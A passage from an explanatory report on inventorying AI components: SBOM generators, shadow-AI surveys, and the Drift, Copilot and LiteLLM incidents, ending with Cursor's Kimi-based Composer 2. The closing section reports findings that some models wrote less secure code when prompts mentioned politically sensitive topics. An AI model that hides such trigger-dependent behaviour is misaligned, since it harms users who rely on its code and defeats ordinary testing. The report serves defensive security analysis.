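20 + 8 + 16.35 + 5.85 + 6.80 = 57.0

The generator then deducts up to about a quarter for missing fields that it classifies as critical or important. After these penalties, scores averaged 54.3 and ranged from 46.6 to 68.7.

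The 20 points for required fields indicate little about the models, because those fields cover things like the file's format and serial number, which the generator supplies itself. Nearly every file had a description of the model, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that was more than placeholder text. About 73% gave a licence, 39% named datasets and 17% mentioned technical limitations.

None of the 97,940 files recorded an intended use. This probably reflects the generator more than the publishers, since some publishers do describe intended uses on their model pages. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the generator produces than of what publishers disclose.

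Every file did have the model's name, version and package URL, which is unsurprising because the user has to give the generator the model's Hugging Face name or address. The generator documents only models that someone has already identified. If the insurer's auditor found the redactor's model file and worked out which model it was, the generator could write much of the entry, but it couldn't have helped the auditor find the file. The study also provides little evidence about hosted commercial models, most of which are not on Hugging Face.

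### Generators that read projects and training records

Other generators start from a project or a training run instead of a model's name. AIBoMGen, for example, runs while developers train a model and records the datasets, software environment and hashes in a signed file. This produces hashes that a customer of the finished model might otherwise never see, but only if the developers used the tool during training.

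*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that takes settings and test results from MLflow, a program in which developers keep records of their models, and other details from code repositories, dataset pages and Hugging Face. If one source lacks a field, AIGen tries the next. For fields that need a written description, it has a language model read the project's scripts and documentation and draft the text.

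Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects after adding MLflow to the projects' training scripts. They rated 59% of the 124 fields it generated as perfect and another 32% as good. Fields copied from structured sources such as MLflow were consistently correct, but the language model sometimes invented details in the fields it drafted. The G7's metadata fields would identify AIGen as the tool that produced the SBOM, but they have no place to record the language model inside AIGen.

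AIGen reads more of a project than the OWASP generator does, but the user still has to choose the project and its sources. When a repository contains several models, the user can specify which one to describe. Training records would not help with the insurer's mail classifier, because the insurer never trained its model. To find unlisted models, the auditor still needs to search source code, bills and logs, and can then add the results to an SBOM.

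Much of the work remains manual, even for known models. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that automated lookups at one large software company could fill in 40% of the fields for third-party models.

### The case for the format, and the objections

A common format could have shortened the Pentagon's search for Claude, in which contractors had to question their suppliers one by one. If each supplier had provided an SBOM for AI, a contractor could have searched the producer field for Anthropic and had a first list of products the same day. That list would not have included software that engineers wrote with Claude's help but that doesn't run Claude. The same kind of search would help if attackers tampered with an open-weight model or a dataset turned out to be contaminated. Morgan Lewis expects customers to ask for these SBOMs more often, even where no law requires them.

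The Hugging Face scores suggest that much of the information will be missing, but this matters less for locating models than the average score implies. The contractor in this example needs the product, the model's name and its producer, and can manage without the training data or energy use. An entry marked "unknown" is also more useful than no entry, because it shows the customer what to ask about. However, a customer might mistake a file full of placeholder text for a complete one.

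Suppliers may also object to revealing what their products contain. The US Commerce Department faced this objection when it wrote rules on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. It had proposed that companies file an SBOM, or a similar list for hardware, every year. After commenters said this information was sensitive, the department instead let companies keep their own records and provide them on request. A software vendor may also want secrecy because a customer who knows which model the product uses might rent that model directly.

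But an SBOM doesn't have to be public. CISA allows suppliers to restrict who can see it and to withhold particular fields. A vendor could keep its training details secret and still name the model's producer. If it withheld the producer's name as well, the customer would at least know that the product contained a model.

Keeping an SBOM current is harder. Cloud services can change so often that delivering a new SBOM each time might overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group counts a model update as an update to the whole system, which should get a new timestamp, but the customer can't record an update to a hosted model unless it knows about the update.

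One remedy is to generate the SBOM from the running software when a customer asks for it. OMB similarly suggests that agencies wanting SBOMs for cloud platforms should require the supplier to provide one for the live system on request. The insurer could do the same for its letter tool, because its model gateway holds the current setting for where requests go. This would keep the supplier's name up to date, though the version might still be unknown.

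None of these remedies shows that an SBOM is complete. A digital signature confirms who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have left out a model by mistake. CISA suggests checking SBOMs with tools that detect unlisted components in a program. Such a tool might find a model supplier's client package in software on the insurer's own servers, but the insurer can't scan the call-centre vendor's server software because it has no copy. The claims handler is also unlikely to write an SBOM for her morning script.

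## What surveys of shadow AI measure

Most writing about unrecorded AI, such as the claims handler's morning script, relies on surveys. When the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, VentureBeat argued that most organisations don't know where their models are. It cited three figures, none of which is a count of models. Only 15% of security chiefs had full visibility into their software supply chains, 49% of workers had adopted AI tools without approval, and shadow AI incidents accounted for 20% of all breaches.

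Such figures mix what employees admit to, what managers believe about their organisations, and what monitoring software records. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell products for finding or controlling shadow AI. This gives them a reason to publicize the most worrying numbers, though it doesn't make those numbers wrong.

### What employees admit

The 49% comes from BlackFog (2026), which sells software that stops data from leaving a company. In November 2025, Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 workers for BlackFog, 1,000 each in the UK and the US, all at companies with more than 500 employees. About 980 of them said they used AI tools their employer had not approved.

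BlackFog also found that 58% of the workers who used unapproved tools relied on free versions, or about 28% of the whole sample. Some news reports gave a larger number for unapproved use by applying the 58% to all employees. TechRadar's *Is 'Shadow AI' a threat to your business?* reported that 58% of employees admitted to using unapproved AI or free public tools. SC Media's *Shadow AI use poses significant risk to businesses, new research reveals* cited that article and shortened this to 58% of workers using unapproved tools. It also reported that 63% found such use acceptable, without mentioning that the question was about employers who offer no approved tool.

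In a less quoted result that matters more for an inventory, 51% of employees said they had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. Each connection may have created an access grant, like the one the insurer's auditor found for the claims mailbox. The share is slightly higher than the 49% who use unapproved tools, perhaps because people also connect approved tools without asking.

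A much larger academic survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), found similar behaviour. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees, between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, helped pay for the study, but a University of Melbourne team conducted the research independently. The team matched most national samples to official statistics on age, gender and region.

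In this survey, 58% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, a group that included people who used it only every few months. Almost half admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and over half avoided revealing when they used it. Only two in five said their employer had a policy on generative AI, so some of the violations may have been of more general policies, such as those on confidential data.

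Gillespie and colleagues asked how often people "intentionally" used AI tools, explaining that this excluded AI that works behind the scenes, such as in email filters. A clerk at the insurer who followed these instructions would leave out the mail classifier. The restriction is reasonable, because people can't report use they don't notice. EIG (2026), a US economic research group, warns that surveys may therefore underestimate the use of AI built into specialized software.

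People don't seem to become more aware of hidden AI as they use visible AI more. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% in two years, but the team found no discernible change in people's awareness that common applications use AI.

### What managers believe

The claim about 20% of breaches comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. IBM sponsored and analysed the research, and the Ponemon Institute conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. When asked whether their organisation had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure.

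The 20% is therefore a share of organisations that had already had a breach, and it doesn't show how common shadow AI is elsewhere. It also depends on what managers had noticed. Of the 600 organisations, 37% had policies for governing AI, and 34% of those regularly audited for unapproved AI. If organisations without a policy didn't audit either, only about 13% of the total audited regularly, and at least four-fifths of those that answered "no" did not. The true share could be well above 20%.

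IBM's figure of $670,000 is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and those with little or none ($4.07 million). It is often quoted as the cost that shadow AI adds to a breach. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost $4.63 million, about $200,000 more than the overall average.

Shadow AI may not have caused even that smaller difference. IBM examined 30 factors one at a time and found a gap of $740,000 between organisations with very complex security systems and those with simpler ones. A large company with old, complex systems may well have both shadow AI and complex security systems, and the two estimates would then partly count the same money. IBM also warns that its sampling was not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

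According to IBM (2026), the next edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled, to 43%. Callahan, in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, restates this as 43% of all security breaches. If Ponemon asked the same question as the year before, the figure is the share of breached organisations that answered "yes", about 259 of the 602, and not a share of incidents or breaches.

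Some of the increase is probably real. But Ponemon recruits a different set of organisations each year, and the term "shadow AI" had a year of publicity between surveys. A manager might now apply it to an incident that would have been recorded as an ordinary data leak in 2025.

VentureBeat's 15% comes from Panorays (2026), which sells software for managing security risks from suppliers. It surveyed 200 chief information security officers at US companies, so the 15% who reported full visibility were about 30 people. Full visibility is a demanding standard, because a security chief who could name 190 of the company's 200 suppliers would have to answer that they lacked it, as would one who could name only ten.

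The question was about suppliers in general, not AI. Panorays's own summary of the survey puts the results under a heading about being unable to see half of the "attack surface", meaning everything an attacker could target. The figure under that heading is that half of the incidents began beyond the companies' direct suppliers, which doesn't measure how many systems the companies can't see.

Even so, this survey comes closer to measuring embedded models than the others do. It found that 41% of security chiefs monitor fourth parties (their suppliers' suppliers), a group that includes the company providing the model behind the insurer's call summarizer. Only 22% had a documented policy for evaluating the risks of AI vendors, and such a policy would help here only if someone recognized the call-centre vendor as an AI vendor.

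### What monitoring software records

Monitoring software doesn't rely on anyone's memory or honesty. *The State of Agent Security 2026* (Reco, 2026) reports that four in five AI tools run without oversight from the IT department. The data come from 62 large enterprises, according to *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds* (Lagonsin, 2026). Reco sells security software for AI, and the report's web page ends with a button for requesting a demonstration.

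This figure is a share of tools, not of employees or of use. Suppose a company has approved 20 AI tools that a thousand people use every day, and 80 others have one occasional user each. Four in five of the company's tools lack oversight, but nearly all of its AI use involves approved ones. Use seems to be concentrated in a few tools. Reco found in an earlier study that OpenAI alone accounted for 53% of shadow AI usage.

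The definition of a tool is also broad. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* notes that it includes browser extensions and MCP servers, which are small programs that connect a model to other software or data. One employee experimenting with agents could easily install a dozen.

Reco's other headline figure is 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* describes as an estimate. A firm with 50 employees and 21 unsanctioned tools would have a rate of 420 per 1,000. A firm with 1,000 employees wouldn't necessarily have 420 different tools, because many employees would choose the same ones.

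Monitoring and surveys can give very different results. Netskope's *2025 Generative AI Cloud and Threat Report* found that nearly one in 20 users in the security company's customer organizations used generative AI apps. At about the same time, 58% of employees in the Melbourne survey said they regularly used AI at work. The Melbourne survey counted more kinds of AI and included use every few months. A company's monitoring software also can't detect AI use on an employee's own phone.

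The same company has published some of the few figures that separate AI applications that people open directly from AI built into other software. In its 2026 report on Europe, 64% of users used AI applications directly, but 95% used applications with built-in AI features, according to Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*. A survey that asked only about tools people open could therefore miss AI in the software of nearly a third of these users. The 95% figure doesn't count embedded models, because people can use an application without its AI features, and not every AI feature runs on a language model.

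*Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) gives the example of a marketing manager who switches on an AI feature in software the company already pays for. It also quotes figures of 80% from Reco and $670,000 from IBM, but neither measures how often employees switch on such features.

Scans of source code come closer to counting components. AISecurityPro, in a promotional mailing for the security company Snyk, describes data from more than 500 early users of a Snyk product that lists the AI in a company's code. The total for all AI components was three times the total for models alone. These early users probably build more AI than most companies, and a scan of their own code wouldn't find models that run on a vendor's servers.

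### How a few words changed the official rate

The US Census Bureau doesn't sell detection products, but its figures also depend heavily on how the question is worded. From September 2023, its regular business survey asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, the bureau replaced that phrase with "any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

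The analysis attributes the jump to the wording, because the old question left out uses such as marketing and administration. An electricity company that used a model only to sort complaints could reasonably have answered "no" in October and "yes" in December. Over the following months the rate stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

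The reworded question may still miss a lot. The main European survey asks about eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and language generation, used for any purpose. In Europe, use for any purpose is about five times as common as use in production. The St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the US rate of 7% in early 2025 and expected about 34% of American firms to be using AI, twice what the reworded question found. The difference may come partly from listing the technologies, because an office manager who doesn't think of the phone system as AI may still know that it turns speech into text.

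Estimates of AI use also depend on whether firms are weighted by size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the bureau's extra questions on AI, which had a response rate of around 10%. It found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function. The share rose to 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more.

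In 23% of firms, workers used AI in their tasks. At least 5% of firms therefore had workers who used AI while the firm itself reported no use in any business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that other firms use AI although their workers don't use it in their tasks. Such a firm could, for example, have an embedded model that sorts mail before anyone reads it.

Payment records give a higher rate of AI adoption. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts it at 46.6% of businesses, based on spending by Ramp's company-card customers. Those customers may not be typical, and a payment for call-centre software doesn't show whether the subscription includes a summarizer.

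### What a survey of embedded components would have to ask

The table shows how the invented insurer's six models would appear in these surveys if the insurer and its staff took part.

| Source | Who or what supplies the answer | What the main figure is a share of | What it would pick up at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackFog | Employees | Workers surveyed | The morning script, if the handler admits to it |
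| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees | Employees surveyed | The morning script |
| IBM | Managers | Organisations with a breach | The morning script, if managers linked it to an incident |
| Panorays | Security chiefs | Security chiefs surveyed | No individual model |
| Reco | Monitoring software | AI tools found | Probably the morning script, through its access grant |
| Census Bureau | One person per business | Businesses | A single "yes" for all six |

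A survey of embedded components could start with a task, as the insurer's auditor did in the interviews, and ask the claims manager which product writes the note after a phone call. The Census Bureau tested a similar draft question in its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), asking whether a business had used AI for operations previously performed by its existing equipment or software. The mail classifier would count if it had replaced a set of sorting rules.

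The claims manager can't answer everything, so the survey would also need answers from the call-centre software's administrator about its settings, from procurement staff about subprocessors, and from the vendor about the model. Surveying vendors would be efficient because one answer could cover thousands of customers. However, some vendors would refuse to name their model supplier.

Each respondent should be able to answer "don't know" as well as "no", and should say what they checked. In its test interviews, the Census Bureau planned to ask people which records or colleagues they would consult, and whether someone else in the company would have been better able to answer. For embedded models, these questions belong in the survey itself, because a "no" from an administrator who has just opened the settings page is much better evidence than one from a director who has never heard of the feature.

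The survey would also need to sample software products, so that it measured the share of products that contain a working language model. Researchers could then check the answers by examining a random sample of those products, as the insurer could with its own programs.

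## Three incidents: Drift, Copilot and LiteLLM

Three incidents in 2025 and 2026 gave many organisations an urgent reason to find out what an AI component could reach. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access grants belonging to Drift, a chat agent for company websites. In January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot was summarizing emails that their own rules should have excluded. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used model gateway. It is easier to judge how much an inventory would have helped from the dated notices and logs these incidents left than from surveys, which rely on what people remember or admit.

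### Drift

Drift, from the sales-software company Salesloft, powers the AI chatbots on many corporate websites. When a visitor asks about prices, such a chatbot can store the enquiry in the site owner's customer database, often Salesforce. It needs an access grant to do so.

An administrator creates the grant by logging in to the database once and approving a set of permissions. The database then issues tokens to the chat agent's supplier. An access token lets the supplier's servers make requests, usually for a short time, and a refresh token lets them get a new access token when the old one expires, so the connection can last for years without anyone logging in again. A thief with both tokens can usually make any request the chat agent can, without needing a password, and those requests will appear in the database's logs as the chat agent's.

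Attackers stole both kinds from Salesloft. Salesloft confirmed that the attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. The stolen tokens connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications. Customers could not have seen the theft because it happened on Salesloft's side.

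From about 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data out of customers' Salesforce databases. Çelebi (2025) reported in *Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations* that the data included keys for Amazon's cloud, tokens for the data platform Snowflake, and passwords. Presumably people had typed these into support requests or notes.

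Customers learned of the theft in stages. On 20 August Salesloft announced "a security issue in the Drift application" and asked them to re-authenticate the connection between Drift and Salesforce, which cancels the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft did not say the tokens had been stolen, so a busy administrator could have taken the request for routine maintenance. Google's security researchers described the data theft publicly on 26 August. They then found that the attackers had also used Drift's access to other systems, including email. By 29 August they were advising customers to treat the tokens for those connections as compromised too, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025).

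Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* restated this as attacks that "affected up to 700 Salesloft customers". Google's wording better fits a count of organisations that needed to check their data than a count of those that had lost some.

An inventory of access grants would have helped most between 20 and 29 August. Each system lists only the grants to its own data, so the Salesforce administrator can see Drift's grant to Salesforce but not its grant to the mail system. A company that did only what Salesloft first asked could have left Drift's other grants open for nine days. With a combined list, it could have cancelled them all on the first day.

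The table shows how the invented insurer could record such a grant, for a chat agent on its own website.

| Field | Example entry | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Service holding the grant | Website chat agent | Matches the name in a supplier's warning |
| System it opens | Customer database | Identifies the administrator to call |
| Permissions | Read and change all customer records | Shows the most a thief could have taken |
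| Permissions the job needs | Add new enquiries | Shows what to remove before any theft |
| Approved by | A marketing manager who has since left | Explains why nobody remembers it |
| Current owner | Head of online sales | Can decide whether to keep it |
| Last use by the chat agent | Fourteen months ago | Suggests that cancelling it is safe |
| Where to cancel it | The database's page of connected apps | Saves time on the day |

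A company might have prevented the theft of its Salesforce data by acting on this list beforehand. If it had stopped using Drift, it could have cancelled the forgotten grant, and if it still used Drift, it could have removed any unneeded permissions. Consulting the list only after Salesloft's alert would have been too late to prevent the known thefts, because the latest took place two days earlier. Knowing the chat agent's normal job could also have helped someone notice the theft. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes exports of significant volumes of data, which would be unusual for a program that normally adds a few enquiries a day.

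In its grant inventory, the insurer should list every service with access to its data, not just AI products, and then mark the ones that use a model. The attackers didn't need Drift's language model, and a chat agent that followed a fixed script could have held the same grant.

An inventory would not have helped people whose data was in another company's database. According to McDermott Will & Schulte, some of the affected companies believe the attackers wanted customers' contact details and support information for later attacks. A firm that had never used Drift might therefore have lost data through a supplier that did, and its own list of grants would not have shown this.

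### Copilot

Copilot can search a user's mailbox to answer questions about it. To exclude some emails, a company can label them "Confidential" and set up a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that bars Copilot from processing anything with that label. For *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, an article attributed to Telkom University, an administrator tested such a rule by sending a labelled message about a fictitious Project Bunny and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label.

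Copilot could still find the message, and the rule only kept its content out of the answer. In early 2026, an error in Microsoft's code made the rule fail for two folders, and Copilot Chat summarized labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. In a statement published by the radio station WFMD, Microsoft said the fault affected emails that the user had written and stored in those folders in desktop Outlook. Inboxes were unaffected. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the earlier emails in a thread, some of which other people wrote.

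The public dates don't establish exactly how long the fault lasted. WFMD gives 21 January as the start date, but according to the administrator's article, customers first reported the fault that day, so it had probably begun earlier. Microsoft had confirmed the fault by 20 February, when Underhill (2026) wrote about it in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*. The company rolled out the fix gradually, so the fault may have ended on different dates for different customers.

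Administrators had little evidence of the problem, because their labels and DLP rules were still in place and a check of the settings would have suggested that everything was working. The administrator who wrote about Project Bunny had noticed nothing wrong before learning from Microsoft's notice that their organisation was affected.

Microsoft has also announced a standard message that users will see when a DLP rule has kept Copilot from using some content. The message makes it easier to recognize when a rule is working. If the rule fails, the user gets a summary, and only someone who was expecting the message would notice that it was missing.

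Microsoft said users got summaries of emails they had written themselves, so the fault probably didn't show one employee's secrets to another. But a language model had processed text that the customer had decided to keep away from it. That could matter to a law firm that had promised a client not to put the client's documents through AI. The firm might also have wanted to know which company's model processed them, since Microsoft had made Anthropic's models available by default to most commercial customers that same month.

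The useful inventory entry here is data reach, a record of what each component can read. The law firm could have used it to see which employees had Copilot and whether Copilot could search their sent mail and drafts, and then gone straight to the labelled emails in those two folders. But an entry copied from the settings would have read "all mail except Confidential", which was wrong while the fault lasted. A safer entry would say that Copilot can search the whole mailbox, and list separately the DLP rule that restricts what Copilot may use and when somebody last tested that rule.

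Even a perfect inventory entry would not have prevented the summaries, because the error was in Microsoft's code. Regular testing might have caught it sooner. An administrator could keep labelled emails about invented projects in a test mailbox and ask Copilot about them every week. Each folder would need an email about a different project, because a test that covered only the inbox would have passed while Copilot was summarizing the drafts.

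### LiteLLM

Some teams run LiteLLM as a gateway on its own server. Others import it into their programs as a package, sometimes without knowing it, as a transitive dependency. A gateway is an attractive target because it holds the keys for every supplier it connects to.

On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index most Python programmers install packages from. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both contained code to collect passwords and keys from the machine and send them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran while building its releases.

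Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the LiteLLM project had not fixed which version of the scanner Trivy to use, so its build system installed a compromised one and gave it access to the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. A software bill of materials for LiteLLM might well have omitted Trivy, because it was a build tool and not part of the finished package.

#### How long the versions were available

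LiteLLM's maintainers put the time from upload to quarantine at about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, an AI company that used the package, gives 46 minutes, with the quarantine at 11:25. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which would put the quarantine at about 13:11, counting from the upload at 10:39.

PyPI's figure is probably right, since it carried out the quarantine. It received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58, which is half an hour after FutureSearch's timeline places the quarantine. The security company Sonatype also found that the versions were available for at least two hours, according to The Record's *Supply chain attack hits widely-used AI package, risks impacting thousands of companies*. A team that used the shorter figure to check its records would have missed more than an hour and a half of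 installations.

It also explains most of the gap between two download counts. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 in the full period. Neither figure measures the number of victims. One participant in *liteLLM compromised?*, a Python forum discussion, notes that many mirror sites automatically download everything on PyPI, sometimes repeatedly. One company's build system can also download the same package hundreds of times a day.

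Estimates of how many organisations the attack reached are even less certain. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK put the number at 2,500 in August, but described this as reconstructed exposure that needed independent verification. Arghire, a reporter at SecurityWeek, later wrote that another firm, SOCRadar, had found that most of these organisations were hit earlier, probably through Trivy. If so, many of them could have searched thoroughly for LiteLLM and missed the source of their problem.

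#### How teams checked

FutureSearch found the malicious code by accident. One of its engineers was using Cursor, a code editor, with a plugin that had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The company already knew its own product used LiteLLM, but a correct inventory of that product would still have missed the copy that the plugin installed.

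Whether a program received a malicious version depended largely on which versions of LiteLLM its developers, or the developers of a package it used, had allowed. For example, "litellm==1.80.0" allows only that version, while "litellm>=1.80" allows any later one, and an installer will normally choose the newest. FutureSearch checked 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 2,054, or 88%, allowed the malicious versions. Users of those packages still had to install or update them during those hours to get a malicious version, so 88% is not the share of users who installed one. FutureSearch also did not count packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

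On a machine that was still running, one command showed the installed version. But build systems often create a temporary machine, install everything, test the program and delete the machine minutes later. The malicious code could have stolen keys in that time, and someone who looked the next day would have found nothing. So teams had to search old build logs for the version numbers.

LiteLLM published scripts, written by a member of its community, that did this for all of an organisation's projects on GitHub or GitLab. They were a quick way to find affected builds but could miss some:

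- The preset search period ended at 12:44 UTC, 27 minutes before the end of the period that PyPI's figures imply. A team that changed the date but not the hours would have missed later builds. LiteLLM's own advice was to check installations until 16:00.
- If a log was missing or the script had no permission to read it, the script skipped that build without a warning.
- The search pattern matched "litellm-1.82.8", as the installer pip writes it, but not "litellm==1.82.8", the form that another installer, uv, usually prints. FutureSearch counted 8,901 downloads of that version through uv.

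Teams that saw "No matches found" should have checked how many logs the script had read, though they could reasonably have felt reassured.

A dependency entry recording each build's date and exact LiteLLM version would have shortened this search from hours to minutes. The dependency graph in an SBOM could also have shown which package had brought LiteLLM in. But a list of packages doesn't show which keys each affected machine could reach, and the team needed to know that because LiteLLM advised replacing all of them.

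#### What would have prevented it

A lock file stops a program from installing a bad version of LiteLLM, provided that somebody created the file before the attack and the installer follows it. Knowing that the program includes LiteLLM is not enough. The lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, including transitive dependencies, so it is both an inventory and a control. PyPI warns that a list of names and versions without hashes is not a lock file. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle for running the gateway, was not affected by the March attack because its maintainers had fixed the versions of its dependencies.

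A lock file protects only the project that uses it. If a developer publishes a package that accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, people who install that package get the newest one, whatever the developer's own lock file contains. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in, for example, the past three days, which would have been more than enough in March. A cooldown also delays security fixes unless the team makes an exception for them, and it works only if somebody else notices the problem first. The bug that crashed FutureSearch's machine made this attack easier to notice.

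In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company had accidentally published a file containing a key in May, then removed the file but failed to cancel the key. On 21 October the attackers used the access they had gained to publish version 1.107.0, which remained on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

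This time the official Docker images were affected as well. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the tags for the latest and stable images pointed to malicious ones until 16:20 German time. A team that had concluded in March that the official image was the safe choice could have pulled a malicious one in October. Checking the signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own release system had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. An SBOM could have listed that version's name, number and hash correctly without showing that it was malicious. A three-day cooldown would again have kept it out.

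Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach from the October release. If an attacker did run models on a company's account, a list of the models normally used there would help the company spot unfamiliar ones on its bill.

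## Identifying the model behind a product

In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, released Composer 2, a language model for writing software. Anysphere advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence" but did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A firm whose programmers used Cursor could have correctly entered "Composer 2" in its model inventory without knowing that it was based on a Chinese model.

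### How outsiders noticed Kimi

A developer who posts on X as Fynn identified the model within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn sent Cursor's network traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards requests and displays them. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". "kimi-k2p5" is a way of writing Kimi K2.5, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score.

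The method worked partly by luck. Fynn noted that Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and Cursor soon blocked it again. The method would also have failed if the internal name had not hinted at the underlying model. The invented insurer could not use it on its call summarizer, because the vendor's servers send the request to the model.

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. VentureBeat's account is more detailed, and a later congressional investigation also credited an independent developer. Both accounts could be partly right if Moonshot's staff examined the model after seeing Fynn's post.

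Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the finding within hours and said that about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. That figure does not show how much of Kimi's behaviour survives in the product. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership.

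Cursor's research team then gave a fuller account in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team had chosen Kimi K2.5 as the base model after comparing candidates on internal tests, including how well each predicted the company's own code. They trained it further on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a copy of the Cursor environment. The next version, Composer 2.5, also builds on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

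### Chinese models in American companies

A November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) uses Cursor, Airbnb, and DoorDash as its three examples. All three companies provided documents and briefed the committees' staff, so the report has better evidence about them than an outsider could have collected.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The summarizer is an embedded model component, much like the insurer's call summarizer.

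DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. The number of separate uses could be higher, since one family can serve several programs. The count also leaves out anything cheaper, and a small model that sorts mail could easily cost less than $5,000.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so searching their invoices for Chinese suppliers would have found nothing. The committees therefore used download figures to suggest how widespread such models are. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This shows that the models are popular, but it doesn't measure what share of American products contain them, because automated systems can download the same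 file many times, as they did with LiteLLM, and people in other countries use the site too.

#### The security argument

The chairmen's argument is mostly about origin. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in a product that other companies buy, and the model may keep behaviour from its original training. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary test of coding ability would miss that unless it included those topics. The finding is a good reason to test a model like Composer 2 carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether Qwen can summarize a complaint about a holiday flat.

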